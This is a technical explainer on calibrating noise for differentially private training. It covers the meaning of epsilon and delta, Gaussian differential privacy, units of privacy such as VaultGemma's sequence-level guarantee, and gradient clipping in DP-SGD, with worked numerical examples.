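# Calibrating noise for differentially private training and unlearning

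## What epsilon and delta promise

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for computations on sensitive data. If an algorithm meets it, the probabilities of its outputs are nearly the same whether or not any one person's data are included. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006. Google, Apple and Microsoft adopted it in the following decade, and the US Census Bureau used it to publish tables from the 2020 census. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) describes the census as its most prominent use so far.

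In machine learning, the usual way to meet the standard is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), a training method that limits how much each example can change the model and adds random noise to every update. Calibrating the noise means finding the weakest noise that still hides any single example. Stronger noise would make the model less accurate than it needs to be. The same arithmetic applies to machine unlearning, which removes an example from a model that has already learned from it.

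Training leaves traces of examples in a model. A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in small steps. At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples and calculates each one's loss, which measures how wrong the model is, and its gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest and how steep that rise would be. It then averages the gradients and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Training often repeats this step thousands of times. An ordinary example's effect is hard to pick out because many similar examples move the weights in similar directions. An odd example, such as a page with somebody's phone number on it, moves them in a direction that few others share. Anyone with access to the finished model can look for that effect, for instance by checking whether the loss on that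 page is suspiciously low. Researchers call this membership inference.

### The definition

The guarantee protects a record, which can be one example, one text sequence or everything that one user contributed. Two datasets S and S′ are neighbours if they differ in one record. Some papers define this as swapping one record for another, and others as adding or removing one. The difference matters later because a swap can change a sum by twice as much as a removal.

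Let M be a randomised algorithm, such as a whole training run, and M(S) its output on the dataset S. In the standard definition, which Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, take as their starting point, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if for every pair of neighbours and every set E of possible outputs

P[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

The datasets are fixed, and the probability comes only from the algorithm's random choices. The inequality must also hold with S and S′ swapped, so a record can neither raise nor lower the chance of any outcome by much.

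Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any training outcome. Suppose a model trained without a certain record would complete a given sentence with a given name in 1% of training runs. At ε = 1 and negligible δ, adding the record can raise that figure to at most 2.7% or lower it to no less than 0.37%, a factor of about 2.7 either way. The factor is only 1.1 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing for an outcome that started at 1%.

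Delta (δ) is a small probability allowed on top of that factor. It has to be small relative to the number of records n. Sarwate and colleagues note that an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen record in full satisfies the definition with δ = 1/n, even though every run exposes someone completely. Practitioners therefore set δ well below 1/n.

The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, including every other record in the dataset, and however much computing power they have. It does not hide facts about the population. A model trained on medical files may reveal that smokers get lung cancer more often, and an insurer may use that against a smoker whose file was not in the training data. Differential privacy limits only the extra risk that comes from including a person's record.

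### Hiding a shift under Gaussian noise

Noise can hide a record only if the record's effect is limited. If an average is taken over n numbers that can have any value, replacing one can move the average arbitrarily far, and Sarwate and colleagues point out that no mechanism can then provide both useful privacy and useful accuracy. If every number lies between 0 and 1, replacing one moves the average by at most 1/n. The sensitivity, Δ, is the largest distance that replacing one record can move a computed quantity before noise is added, so here it is 1/n. For a vector, such as a gradient with one coordinate per parameter, distance means straight-line length, or the L2 norm. Gradients have no natural maximum length, so DP-SGD first shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length.

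The Gaussian mechanism publishes the computed quantity plus noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. With the record absent, the published value falls somewhere on a bell curve of width s. With the record present, it falls on a bell curve of the same width whose centre lies at most Δ away. An observer who sees one value and wants to know which curve it came from has an easy task if the centres are far apart compared with the width, and a nearly hopeless one if they are close. A single number therefore describes what remains visible:

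μ = Δ/s.

The same holds in many dimensions. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so only its component along the line between the two centres makes them harder to tell apart, and the problem reduces to the one-dimensional case. *One-Shot Private Confidence Regions via Resampling* (2026) states that noise of standard deviation Δ/μ on each coordinate gives the value μ, regardless of the number of coordinates d. Accuracy still depends on d, because the total length of the noise vector grows roughly as s√d, so a model with more parameters receives more noise overall for the same privacy.

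### What a membership test can still find

Someone testing for membership can go wrong by flagging a record that was not in the data (a false alarm) or by passing over one that was (a miss). Fewer false alarms mean more misses. The trade-off curve gives the lowest miss rate that any test can reach at each false-alarm rate α. For two bell curves that stand μ standard deviations apart, Dong and colleagues give it as

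miss rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function.

For example, if μ = 1 and a tester accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, the best test flags the record whenever the published value is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the "absent" centre. The "present" centre is one standard deviation higher, so the threshold is only 0.645 standard deviations above it. A normal variable falls below that point 74% of the time, so the test misses 74% of members and catches 26%. Blind guessing would catch 5% at the same false-alarm rate. If half of the candidate records were members, about 84% of the flagged records would be members.

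An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if no test on its output can do better than this curve allows. The output does not have to be Gaussian, so μ can also describe a complete training run. Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. They consider μ = 3 hardly private, because a tester can keep both error rates at 7%.

### Two rules for the noise

In practice someone usually fixes ε and δ first and then needs s. The classical rule, which textbooks still print, is

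s = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

Its proof covers only ε below 1. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, traced its slack to two shortcuts. Both concern the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the observed output under S and under S′. The classical proof requires this loss to stay below ε except with probability δ, which is more than the definition demands, and it then bounds the probability of larger losses with an approximation that errs on the high side. Balle and Wang removed both. They proved that the Gaussian mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if

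Φ(Δ/(2s) − εs/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/(2s) − εs/Δ) ≤ δ.

This condition has no closed-form solution for s, but its left side decreases as s grows, so a computer can find the smallest sufficient s by repeatedly halving an interval.

For ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and Δ = 1, the classical rule gives s ≈ 4.84 and the exact condition gives s ≈ 3.73. The classical rule adds 69% more noise variance than the exact condition requires. According to the exact condition, s = 4.84 achieves a δ of about 4 × 10⁻⁸, some 250 times smaller than the target. For the average of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, where a replacement moves the result by at most 0.001, the exact condition allows noise of standard deviation 0.0037, which is small relative to an average near one half.

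The classical rule gives too much noise at small ε and, outside the range of its proof, too little at large ε. As ε approaches zero, its noise grows without bound, although Balle and Wang show that s = Δ/(2δ) is enough even at ε = 0. They also prove that, for any δ of practical interest, the noise cannot fall below Δ/√(2ε), while the classical formula shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/ε. The rule fails well before it reaches that floor. At ε = 10, δ = 10⁻⁵ and Δ = 1, it gives s ≈ 0.48, but the exact condition puts the true δ at about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the target. The correct value is s ≈ 0.50. A few lines of code can solve the exact condition, so there is no reason to use the classical rule.

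The exact condition shows that δ is not, as is often assumed, the probability that privacy fails. As the research blog post *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?* notes, a privacy loss that stays below ε with probability 1 − δ implies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, but the converse is false. In the example with s = 3.73, the loss exceeds 1 with probability about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, sixteen times δ. The guarantee still holds because the definition weighs each overshoot by its size, and the overshoots are typically less than 0.1.

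### One pair is one point on a curve

The exact condition depends on s only through μ = Δ/s, and a Gaussian mechanism with a given μ satisfies it for a range of (ε, δ) pairs. With s = 3.73 and Δ = 1, for example, the mechanism is both (1, 10⁻⁵)-private and (0.5, 0.004)-private. The table compares the values for Δ = 1.

| Noise s | μ | Members caught at 5% false alarms | Members caught at 1% false alarms | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
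|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.73 | 0.27 | 8.4% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 13% | 3.4% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 26% | 9.2% | 4.4 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 91% | 75% | about 17 |

A reader who knows only one (ε, δ) pair has to assume the worst mechanism consistent with it. The pair guarantees only that a test with false-alarm rate α catches at most a share e^ε·α + δ of members. For ε = 1 and 5% false alarms, that limit is 13.6%, while the Gaussian mechanism in the first row allows 8.4%. The gap can be much larger at larger ε. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) examines a DP-SGD run from published work on image classifiers. At 10% false alarms, the run's full trade-off curve limits detection to 61%, while its single pair at δ = 10⁻⁵ limits detection only to 99.95%, which is almost no protection.

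Values of ε also can't be compared directly when they are given at different δ. Gomez and colleagues describe a realistic mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ that is more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They recommend reporting μ instead. The argument is strong for DP-SGD, because a single μ reproduced the full curve almost exactly in the runs they examined. It is weaker for mechanisms with other kinds of noise, whose curves have different shapes.

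### Later processing and repeated releases

Further computation on a private output cannot weaken its guarantee, as long as it does not use the data again. The attacker could have run the same computation, and the trade-off curve already covers every test the attacker could build. In a trained model, noise on the gradients therefore also protects the weights, the saved checkpoints and every answer the model later gives. An analyst can also remove some of the noise from a result without weakening the guarantee. Balle and Wang did this for averages of 500 vectors at ε = 0.01, using only the known distribution of the noise, and their denoised averages were more accurate than those of every other method they tried, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

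Going back to the data costs privacy again, because an attacker can combine the outputs and average the noise away. The simplest way to keep count is to add. If each of k releases is (ε, δ)-private, all of them together are (kε, kδ)-private; *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) proves the version without δ. This sum is safe but wasteful. For Gaussian mechanisms Dong and colleagues give the exact rule, which is that the squares of μ add:

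μ_total = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_k²).

The rule follows from Pythagoras's theorem, because each release contributes a shift along its own axis and the total shift is the diagonal. It still holds when each release depends on the earlier ones, as in training, where every gradient depends on the weights that the previous noisy steps produced.

Simple addition and the exact rule give very different totals. Suppose the mechanism with ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and s = 3.73 runs 100 times on the same data with fresh noise. Simple addition gives ε = 100 at δ = 10⁻³. Under the exact rule, μ rises tenfold, from 0.27 to 2.7, which corresponds to ε ≈ 14.4 at the original δ. Holding the total at ε = 1 requires ten times the noise on each release, s ≈ 37, whereas simple addition would suggest closer to a hundred times. The noise needed per release grows with the square root of the number of releases, which is largely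 why private training with thousands of steps is feasible. DP-SGD also gains privacy from using only a random fraction of the records at each step. The sum of squares does not capture that gain, so a numerical procedure called an accountant computes the total for a real training run.

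## Choosing the unit of privacy, epsilon and delta

A privacy accountant can return ε = 2 both when each record is one sentence and when each record is everything one person wrote, but the two guarantees protect that person to very different degrees. Anyone planning private training therefore has to define a record, and decide when two datasets count as neighbours, before interpreting ε.

### What counts as one record

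Under example-level privacy, a record is a single item, such as an image, a message or a row in a table. This works well as long as each person supplied only one item. In its December 2023 draft guidelines on differential privacy, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave an example of what goes wrong otherwise, in which a coffee stand sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month and one customer buys 610 of them. Noise that hides any single sale may still let an observer work out whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. NIST considered the unit of privacy in many ways more important than ε for real-world privacy.

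Under user-level privacy, a record is all of one user's data, and NIST called this an excellent default. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, give the example of a banking assistant. A customer's account number may come up in many chats. Example-level noise limits what the model learns from each chat, but the model can still memorise the number from all of them together. User-level noise limits what the model learns from all of the customer's chats combined.

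Protecting whole users rather than single examples lowers accuracy. Trainers usually limit each user to k examples and discard the rest. If all k fall into one batch, removing the user can change the summed gradients by kC instead of C, where C is the clipping norm, so the same ε needs k times the noise. Each record is also hidden among fewer others, since a million messages from 10,000 users count as only 10,000 records. Ponomareva and colleagues put the minimum for private fine-tuning of language models in the tens of thousands of records. A group of hospitals that counted each hospital as one record would rarely have that many.

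Many organisations compromise on a smaller unit, such as everything a user did on one day, which hides what the user did on any single day but not a habit repeated over many days. Others attribute data too narrowly. If a dataset assigns each email only to its sender, a secret that a user's friends mention in their own emails has no user-level protection. Assigning each email to everyone who sent or received it fixes this, but the trainer then has to select a subset of emails in which nobody appears more than a fixed number of times.

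A user is not always one person. OpenDP's *The Local Model*, a page from an open-source privacy project, points out that a taxi passenger who opens a new account for every trip gets little more than example-level protection. Protection weakens gradually as a person adds accounts. If the guarantee for each account is ε = 1, a person with two accounts has ε = 2. In general, an (ε, δ) guarantee for each record implies kε for someone with k records and multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε).

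This conversion matters for *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a one-billion-parameter language model of the same name. Google trained the model from scratch with DP-SGD at ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google counted these sequences after sampling documents into the training mixture and packing them together. The sampling could pick the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. Repeated sequences count as separate records, and a long document spreads over several sequences.

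If a page with somebody's phone number fits into one sequence and enters the mixture twice, the conversion gives ε = 4 for that page. If it enters seven times, the result is ε = 14 with δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is almost no protection. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that such conversions can be loose, so the real protection may be better. But the stated ε of 2 applies to one sequence, and anyone who wants to know what the model could reveal about a document or a person has to use a larger ε.

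### Which datasets are neighbours

The neighbour rule sets the sensitivity. Because DP-SGD clips every gradient to length at most C, adding or removing a record changes the sum of the gradients by at most C. Replacing a record can change it by up to 2C, since the old and new gradients can point in opposite directions. The zero-out rule swaps a record for a blank one whose gradient is zero, which brings the sensitivity back to C. Both datasets have the same size n, so the trainer can treat n as public. Google used the zero-out rule for VaultGemma.

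For a single Gaussian release with noise s = 3.73C, the exact condition from the previous section gives ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ under add-or-remove or zero-out. Under replacement, the same noise gives ε of about 2.2, and reaching ε = 1 takes twice the noise. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a replace guarantee as roughly twice as strong as the others at equal ε. If a model card states ε = 2 without the neighbour rule, readers cannot tell whether it means the stronger or the weaker guarantee.

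### Reading epsilon as odds

The factor e^ε also limits how much an attacker's beliefs can change. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model multiplies the attacker's odds that a record was in the training data by a ratio: the probability of getting that model with the record, divided by the probability without it. When δ is zero, this ratio is at most e^ε, so an attacker who starts at even odds can assign a probability of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) to the record having been in the data.

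| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

An attacker's initial suspicion greatly affects how certain they can become at moderate ε, but hardly matters at ε = 8. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines gives a similar example on his blog, *Ted is writing things*, in which ε = 7 allows a 10% suspicion to grow to more than 99%.

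With δ above zero, a few rare outputs can let an attacker exceed these limits. The average success rate of a guess at even odds still can't exceed (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε), which is practically the same as the bound for δ = 0. With Gaussian noise, the success rate stays well below this bound. The Gaussian mechanism with ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ = 0.27, and the best guess against it is right only 55% of the time.

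The table can also be read in reverse. In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) propose that practitioners first decide how high an attacker's odds may rise and then convert that limit into ε. Suppose a hospital decides that an attacker who starts out 1% sure of something about a patient should end up at most 10% sure. The attacker's odds may then rise from 1:99 to 1:9, a factor of 11, so ε is ln 11, or about 2.4. The hospital can defend that figure to patients more easily than one copied from another project, but it has to guess what attackers already believe.

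### Why delta must be far below 1/n

Another algorithm goes through the dataset and publishes each record in full with probability δ. Removing one record changes the output only in the runs that would have published it, so the algorithm satisfies the definition with ε = 0. It also exposes nδ records on average. With a million records and δ = 10⁻⁵, that is an average of ten people per run, even though the reported ε is 0.

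At δ = 1/n, the algorithm exposes one record on average, and it exposes at least one in 63% of runs. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest δ = 1/n^1.1, where n is the number of records in the chosen unit, or the number of users for a user-level guarantee. For a million records this gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the algorithm exposes at least one record in about 22% of runs. An organisation that relies on δ alone to rule out such exposure needs a value several orders of magnitude below 1/n.

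DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, which can produce any output from any dataset, so no output proves that a record was in the training data. NIST therefore considered δ less critical for Gaussian mechanisms and suggested 10⁻⁵ for most conversions. That exceeds 1/n for any dataset with more than 100,000 records, so it is safe only if the reader knows that the noise was Gaussian.

VaultGemma, for example, was trained on 13 trillion tokens. If they fill about 12.7 billion sequences, 1/n is roughly 8 × 10⁻¹¹, slightly below the stated δ. The values of ε and δ alone therefore don't rule out an algorithm that exposes one or two sequences in full, but the training method described in the report does.

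### What guidance recommends and what organisations use

Most current advice on ε goes back to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), an earlier guide with the same lead author as *How to DP-fy Your Data*. It sorts values into tiers:

- ε up to 1 gives a strong formal guarantee, but often at a large cost in accuracy.
- ε up to 10 gives reasonable protection for many applications.
- Above 10, the guarantee alone is not sufficient evidence that the data are anonymous, and the trainer may need other evidence, such as tests with real attacks.

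The tiers assume user-level privacy, or example-level privacy with one example per user, under the add-or-remove or zero-out rule. They do not carry over to a sequence-level ε like VaultGemma's. The guide describes the limit of 10 as a widely used but undocumented goal. The case for it rests on experience with attacks rather than on the definition, which at ε = 10 allows an attacker who starts at even odds to become 99.995% certain, as the table above shows.

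NIST's draft also treated ε ≤ 1 as strong in most cases. It described the protection as less clear for ε from 1 to 20, where many deployments lie, because experiments had found that values at the upper end do not always protect people. NIST published the final version, Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, in March. In NIST's announcement, co-author Gary Howarth said that there is "no simple answer" to balancing privacy and usefulness, and that the question has to be settled for each application.

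Specialists disagree about the values of ε and δ too. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *We Need a Standard*, interviewed 12 experts about what a privacy label for a deployment should contain. Five regarded ε ≤ 4 as common or ideal, two accepted values up to 10, and one thought that even 20 might be acceptable for high-dimensional data. They disagreed even more about δ. One expert proposed 1/(n log n), which is about 7 × 10⁻⁸ for a million records, and another proposed 1/√n, which is 10⁻³. With δ = 10⁻³, the algorithm that publishes random records would expose a thousand of the million people.

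The experts agreed much more closely on what to disclose. Their lists included ε, δ, the unit of privacy, the mechanism, and settings such as the clipping norm, noise multiplier and batch size. They also wanted to know who handles the raw data and how the system performed against real attacks. Seven of the 12 said that people often overlook the unit in discussions. One suspected that some companies advertise user-level privacy but protect individual devices, so a person with a phone and a laptop counts as two users.

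According to Desfontaines's list of deployments, Google's dataset of search trends for medical symptoms uses ε = 1.68, and a Google Shopping system that decides which pages to crawl uses ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁹. Both values of ε are small, but each covers only one user's activity on one day. For someone who searched for symptoms on 30 days, the daily values add up to a limit of about ε = 50. The dataset may still protect that person in practice, but its formal guarantee is too weak to be useful for a month-long illness.

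*Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that ε spans a wider range in industry than in academic research, and that companies disclose too little about their settings. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* describes a public registry intended to make comparison easier. Its prototype covered 21 deployments in a common format. Howarth, Altman and colleagues (2025) describe a similar plan in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, a NIST draft.

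### Whether a large epsilon means anything

Critics argue that a guarantee with a large ε is only nominal. *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon* (2014) notes that at ε = 20 the definition constrains an outcome only if its probability without the record is below e⁻²⁰, about two in a billion. An outcome that is nearly impossible without the record may therefore become certain with it. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) objects that most practical applications use unreasonably large values, some above 50. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) quotes a warning from the inventors of differential privacy that a large ε can allow "a form of privacy theatre".

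Defenders reply that the bound describes an attacker who rarely exists. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) points out that the limit of e^ε/(1 + e^ε) applies to someone who knows every record except one. A realistic attacker is also unsure about the other records, and this uncertainty acts like additional noise. The paper formalizes this idea and derives limits on what such an attacker can achieve. The argument is sound, but it depends on assumptions about what attackers know, and avoiding those assumptions is one of the main attractions of differential privacy. It fits hospital files better than text from the public web, because anyone can collect much of that text.

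A large ε may also be an artefact of the calculation. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) observe in *That which we call private* that better analysis has sometimes lowered the ε of an unchanged algorithm by orders of magnitude, which tightens the upper bound on leakage without changing the leakage itself. Reducing a guarantee to one (ε, δ) pair can likewise make it look weaker than it is. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ of about 1.7, so the best guess about membership at even prior odds is right 80% of the time, compared with the 99.97% that ε = 8 alone would allow.

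Even so, ε = 8 is not reassuring. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best test against the same mechanism catches about 25% of members, 25 times as many as blind guessing would. The guarantee for the 2020 US census is not reassuring either. The Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for its redistricting data. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, recalculated the guarantee without reducing it to a single (ε, δ) pair. They found that it limits tests as tightly as a guarantee with δ = 0 and ε = 4.25 at a 1% false-alarm rate, or ε = 2.94 at 5%. Those limits still allow a test to catch up to 70% of members at the 1% rate and 95% at the 5% rate.

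Failed attacks on models trained at a large ε do not prove that the value is safe. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019) found that, as ε increased, the formal bound became meaningless well before any of its three attacks detected leakage. The same experiments showed that tighter accounting permits less noise at the same ε, and that less noise makes attacks more successful. A model trained at ε = 8 with a modern accountant may therefore have been trained with less noise than the ε = 8 models that older attacks failed against. Anyone who relies on a large ε needs to run attacks on the model in question, and those only show what current methods can find.

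*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that the dispute over ε draws attention away from more important choices, namely the neighbour rule and the definition of the algorithm's output. The Google datasets with daily units support that view, since lowering ε from 1.68 to 1 would change a regular user's protection much less than moving from a daily unit to a user-level one.

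### What no value of epsilon covers

Facts that many records share get weaker protection than facts in a single record. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a family whose members all discuss one relative's medical condition. If five users mention it, a user-level guarantee of ε = 1 becomes ε = 5 for that fact. If a few hundred people repeat a rumour about someone, the model may learn it in full without violating the guarantee.

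The guarantee also covers only the private computation. It doesn't protect the raw data from theft, however much noise the trainer added. Google built VaultGemma's tokenizer without differential privacy, so the stated ε covers the training of the weights but not the vocabulary. Fine-tuning leaves a larger gap. If a company uses DP-SGD only to fine-tune an existing language model on its own data, it protects that data, but the model may already have memorised phone numbers and addresses during its original training, and private fine-tuning doesn't remove them.

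## Clipping gradients and adding noise in one training step

DP-SGD adds noise at every training step because one record's effect on a single step is easy to limit. Adding noise once, to the finished weights, would require a bound on how far one record can move them, and nobody has a useful bound for neural networks. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), who introduced DP-SGD in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, argued that noise strong enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

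Shuang Song, Kamalika Chaudhuri and Anand Sarwate studied noisy gradient steps in 2013. In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014) trained on one random record per step and showed that the random choice reduces privacy loss enough to allow n² steps on n records. Their proofs covered convex problems, where every local minimum is a global one, and assumed a known maximum length for every gradient. Neural network gradients have no such known maximum, so Abadi and colleagues imposed one by scaling down longer gradients.

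### The step, with numbers

One step of DP-SGD works as follows:

1. Draw a batch at random, including each of the n records independently with probability q = B/n.
2. Compute the gradient g of each record separately.
3. Clip each gradient by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is its length. A gradient longer than C keeps its direction and shrinks to length C, and a shorter one stays as it is.
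4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
6. Divide by a fixed number, usually the expected batch size B.
7. Multiply by the learning rate and subtract the result from the weights.

In an example with C = 1, a model has two weights and a batch has four records with gradients (3, 4), (0.6, 0), (0, −0.5) and (−1, 0). The first gradient has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The other gradients have length at most 1 and stay unchanged. The clipped sum is (0.2, 0.3). Without the first record it would be (−0.4, −0.5), so that record moves the sum by a distance of 1. Without clipping, it would move the sum by 5.

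With σ = 1, the noise on each coordinate has standard deviation 1. Suppose the random draw is (0.7, −1.1). The noisy sum is then (0.9, −0.8), and dividing by 4 gives (0.225, −0.2). At a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change by (−0.0225, 0.02).

An attacker who knows the other three gradients and the noisy sum can try to infer whether the first record was in the batch. The noisy sum lies 1.30 from the noiseless sum with the record and 1.33 from the noiseless sum without it, so an attacker who started at even odds would be 51% sure the record was there. Other noise draws reveal more, and over many draws the best guess is right 69% of the time, because the two noiseless sums are one standard deviation apart (μ = 1/σ = 1). This calculation leaves out the extra protection from drawing the batch at random.

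In this tiny batch the noise is much larger than the signal, whose length is only 0.36. With 4,000 records in the same proportions, the clipped sum would be (200, 300) and the noise would stay the same size. A larger model increases the noise, since the length of the noise vector grows as σC√d. *VaultGemma* used an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and σ of about 0.614 to train a model with one billion parameters. After dividing by the expected batch size, the noise vector was about 0.04C long, while an average of clipped gradients can be at most C long.

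### Why C drops out of the privacy calculation

If C were 2 in the example, clipping would shrink the first gradient to (1.2, 1.6). The record could then move the sum by 2, but the noise would also have standard deviation 2, so the attack would be exactly as hard as before. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, express this by dividing the noisy sum by σC. The noise then has standard deviation 1 and a record shifts the result by at most 1/σ, neither of which depends on C. A privacy accountant therefore needs only q, σ and T.

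In experiments from *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), raising the clipping norm C from 1 to 10 hardly changed the measured leakage from models with a claimed ε of 8.

### How clipping distorts learning

C still matters for accuracy, because clipping changes which weights training settles on. Suppose a model has a single weight w and is trained to fit the values 1, 2 and 9 by minimizing half the squared error. The gradient for a value x is w − x. The best answer is the mean, w = 4, where the three gradients are 3, 2 and −5 and cancel out. Clipping with C = 1 changes them to 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1, so training lowers w until it reaches the median, w = 2, where the clipped gradients are 1, 0 and −1 and cancel out.

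With C = 3, training settles at w = 3, and with C = 5 it reaches the correct answer, w = 4. But the noise at C = 5 is five times as strong as at C = 1. Raising C can therefore reduce the systematic error from clipping, but it increases the random error from noise.

The convergence bound in *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (2026) has separate terms for the random error from noise and the systematic error from clipping. The noise term grows with the number of parameters and with the square of the clipping threshold C, and a smaller learning rate reduces it. More training also averages out some of the random error. The clipping term shrinks as C grows, but neither a smaller learning rate nor extra steps reduce it.

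The distortion is also uneven. In the example, the unusual value 9 loses most of its influence. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) warns that using a single C can suppress updates from a minority group whose gradients tend to be longer, which can make the model less accurate for that group.

### Setting the clipping norm

Abadi and colleagues suggested setting the clipping threshold C to the median length of the unclipped gradients over the course of training. They used C = 4 for each layer of a network that read handwritten digits and C = 3 for one that classified small colour photographs. Since the gradient lengths depend on private records, a trainer has to measure them on similar public data or treat the measurement as another private release and include it in the privacy accounting.

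*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) cites a 2019 theoretical result by Amin and colleagues that the best clipping threshold C is the (1 − 1/(bε)) quantile of the gradient lengths in a batch of b records. When each gradient is a single number, raising C by a small amount h keeps h more of every gradient that is still clipped, but adds roughly h/ε of noise to the sum. These effects balance when about 1/ε records are still clipped. With 100 records and ε = 1 for the step, this rule clips only the longest gradient.

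This does not carry over to large models. The length of the noise vector is proportional to C√d, so with millions of parameters it can be better to clip nearly every gradient. Google DeepMind's *Tutorial of DP-SGD LoRA fine-tuning Gemma3 in Keras on SAMSum dataset* (2025), which adapts a four-billion-parameter language model to summarise chats, sets C = 0.001. This probably clips every gradient, so that only the direction of each record's gradient affects the update. As long as every gradient is clipped, changing C only rescales the update, which the trainer can undo by adjusting the learning rate.

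*When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) calls the accuracy of DP-SGD notoriously sensitive to the clipping threshold C. Some of that sensitivity may come from the learning rate, because changing C while keeping the learning rate fixed also changes the size of each step. For a large model, a reasonable approach is to start with a small C and focus on tuning the learning rate.

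Normalised clipping scales every gradient to the same length, including the short ones. The privacy calculation stays the same because no record contributes more than C. In the four-record example, the normalised sum is (0.6, −0.2), while the unclipped sum is (2.6, 3.5). The second weight would move in the wrong direction because normalising doubles the gradient (0, −0.5). Short gradients often come from records that the model already handles well, so normalising can give those records too much weight. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) describes a variant, DP-PSAC, that avoids this overweighting.

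Adaptive clipping, which Galen Andrew and colleagues proposed in 2021, adjusts C during training. The trainer chooses what fraction of the gradients should be shorter than C, such as half. At each step the software counts the gradients shorter than C, adds noise to the count, and raises or lowers C to move toward that fraction. One record changes the count by at most 1, so in a large batch the count adds little privacy loss. The trainer doesn't have to search for C, but clipping still distorts the gradients. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) proves that clipping at a fixed quantile has a bias much like that of a constant C, which can prevent convergence, and gives a schedule of quantiles and learning rates that removes the bias.

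### Computing a gradient for every record

Ordinary training software returns only the total gradient of a batch, and clipping that total doesn't limit each record's effect to C. In the example, the unclipped sum (2.6, 3.5) would shrink to (0.6, 0.8). Without the first record, the sum would be (−0.4, −0.5), which is 1.64 away from the clipped total, more than C. In the worst case, one record could move the clipped total by 2C. Noise large enough to hide such a change would overwhelm the clipped total however large the batch, because that total is never longer than C.

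To clip, the software needs the length of each record's gradient, but storing all the gradients takes a lot of memory. At four bytes per number, one gradient of a one-billion-parameter model takes 4 GB, and the gradients for VaultGemma's expected batch would take about 2,000 TB. Google therefore processed four sequences at a time on each of 2,048 chips and repeated this 64 times per update, enough for 524,288 sequences. This worked because every chip held the whole model. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that when a model is too large for one chip, training software splits the gradient across chips, so no complete gradient of a single record is available to clip. They put the size of one complete gradient at more than 100 GB for a model with over 30 billion parameters.

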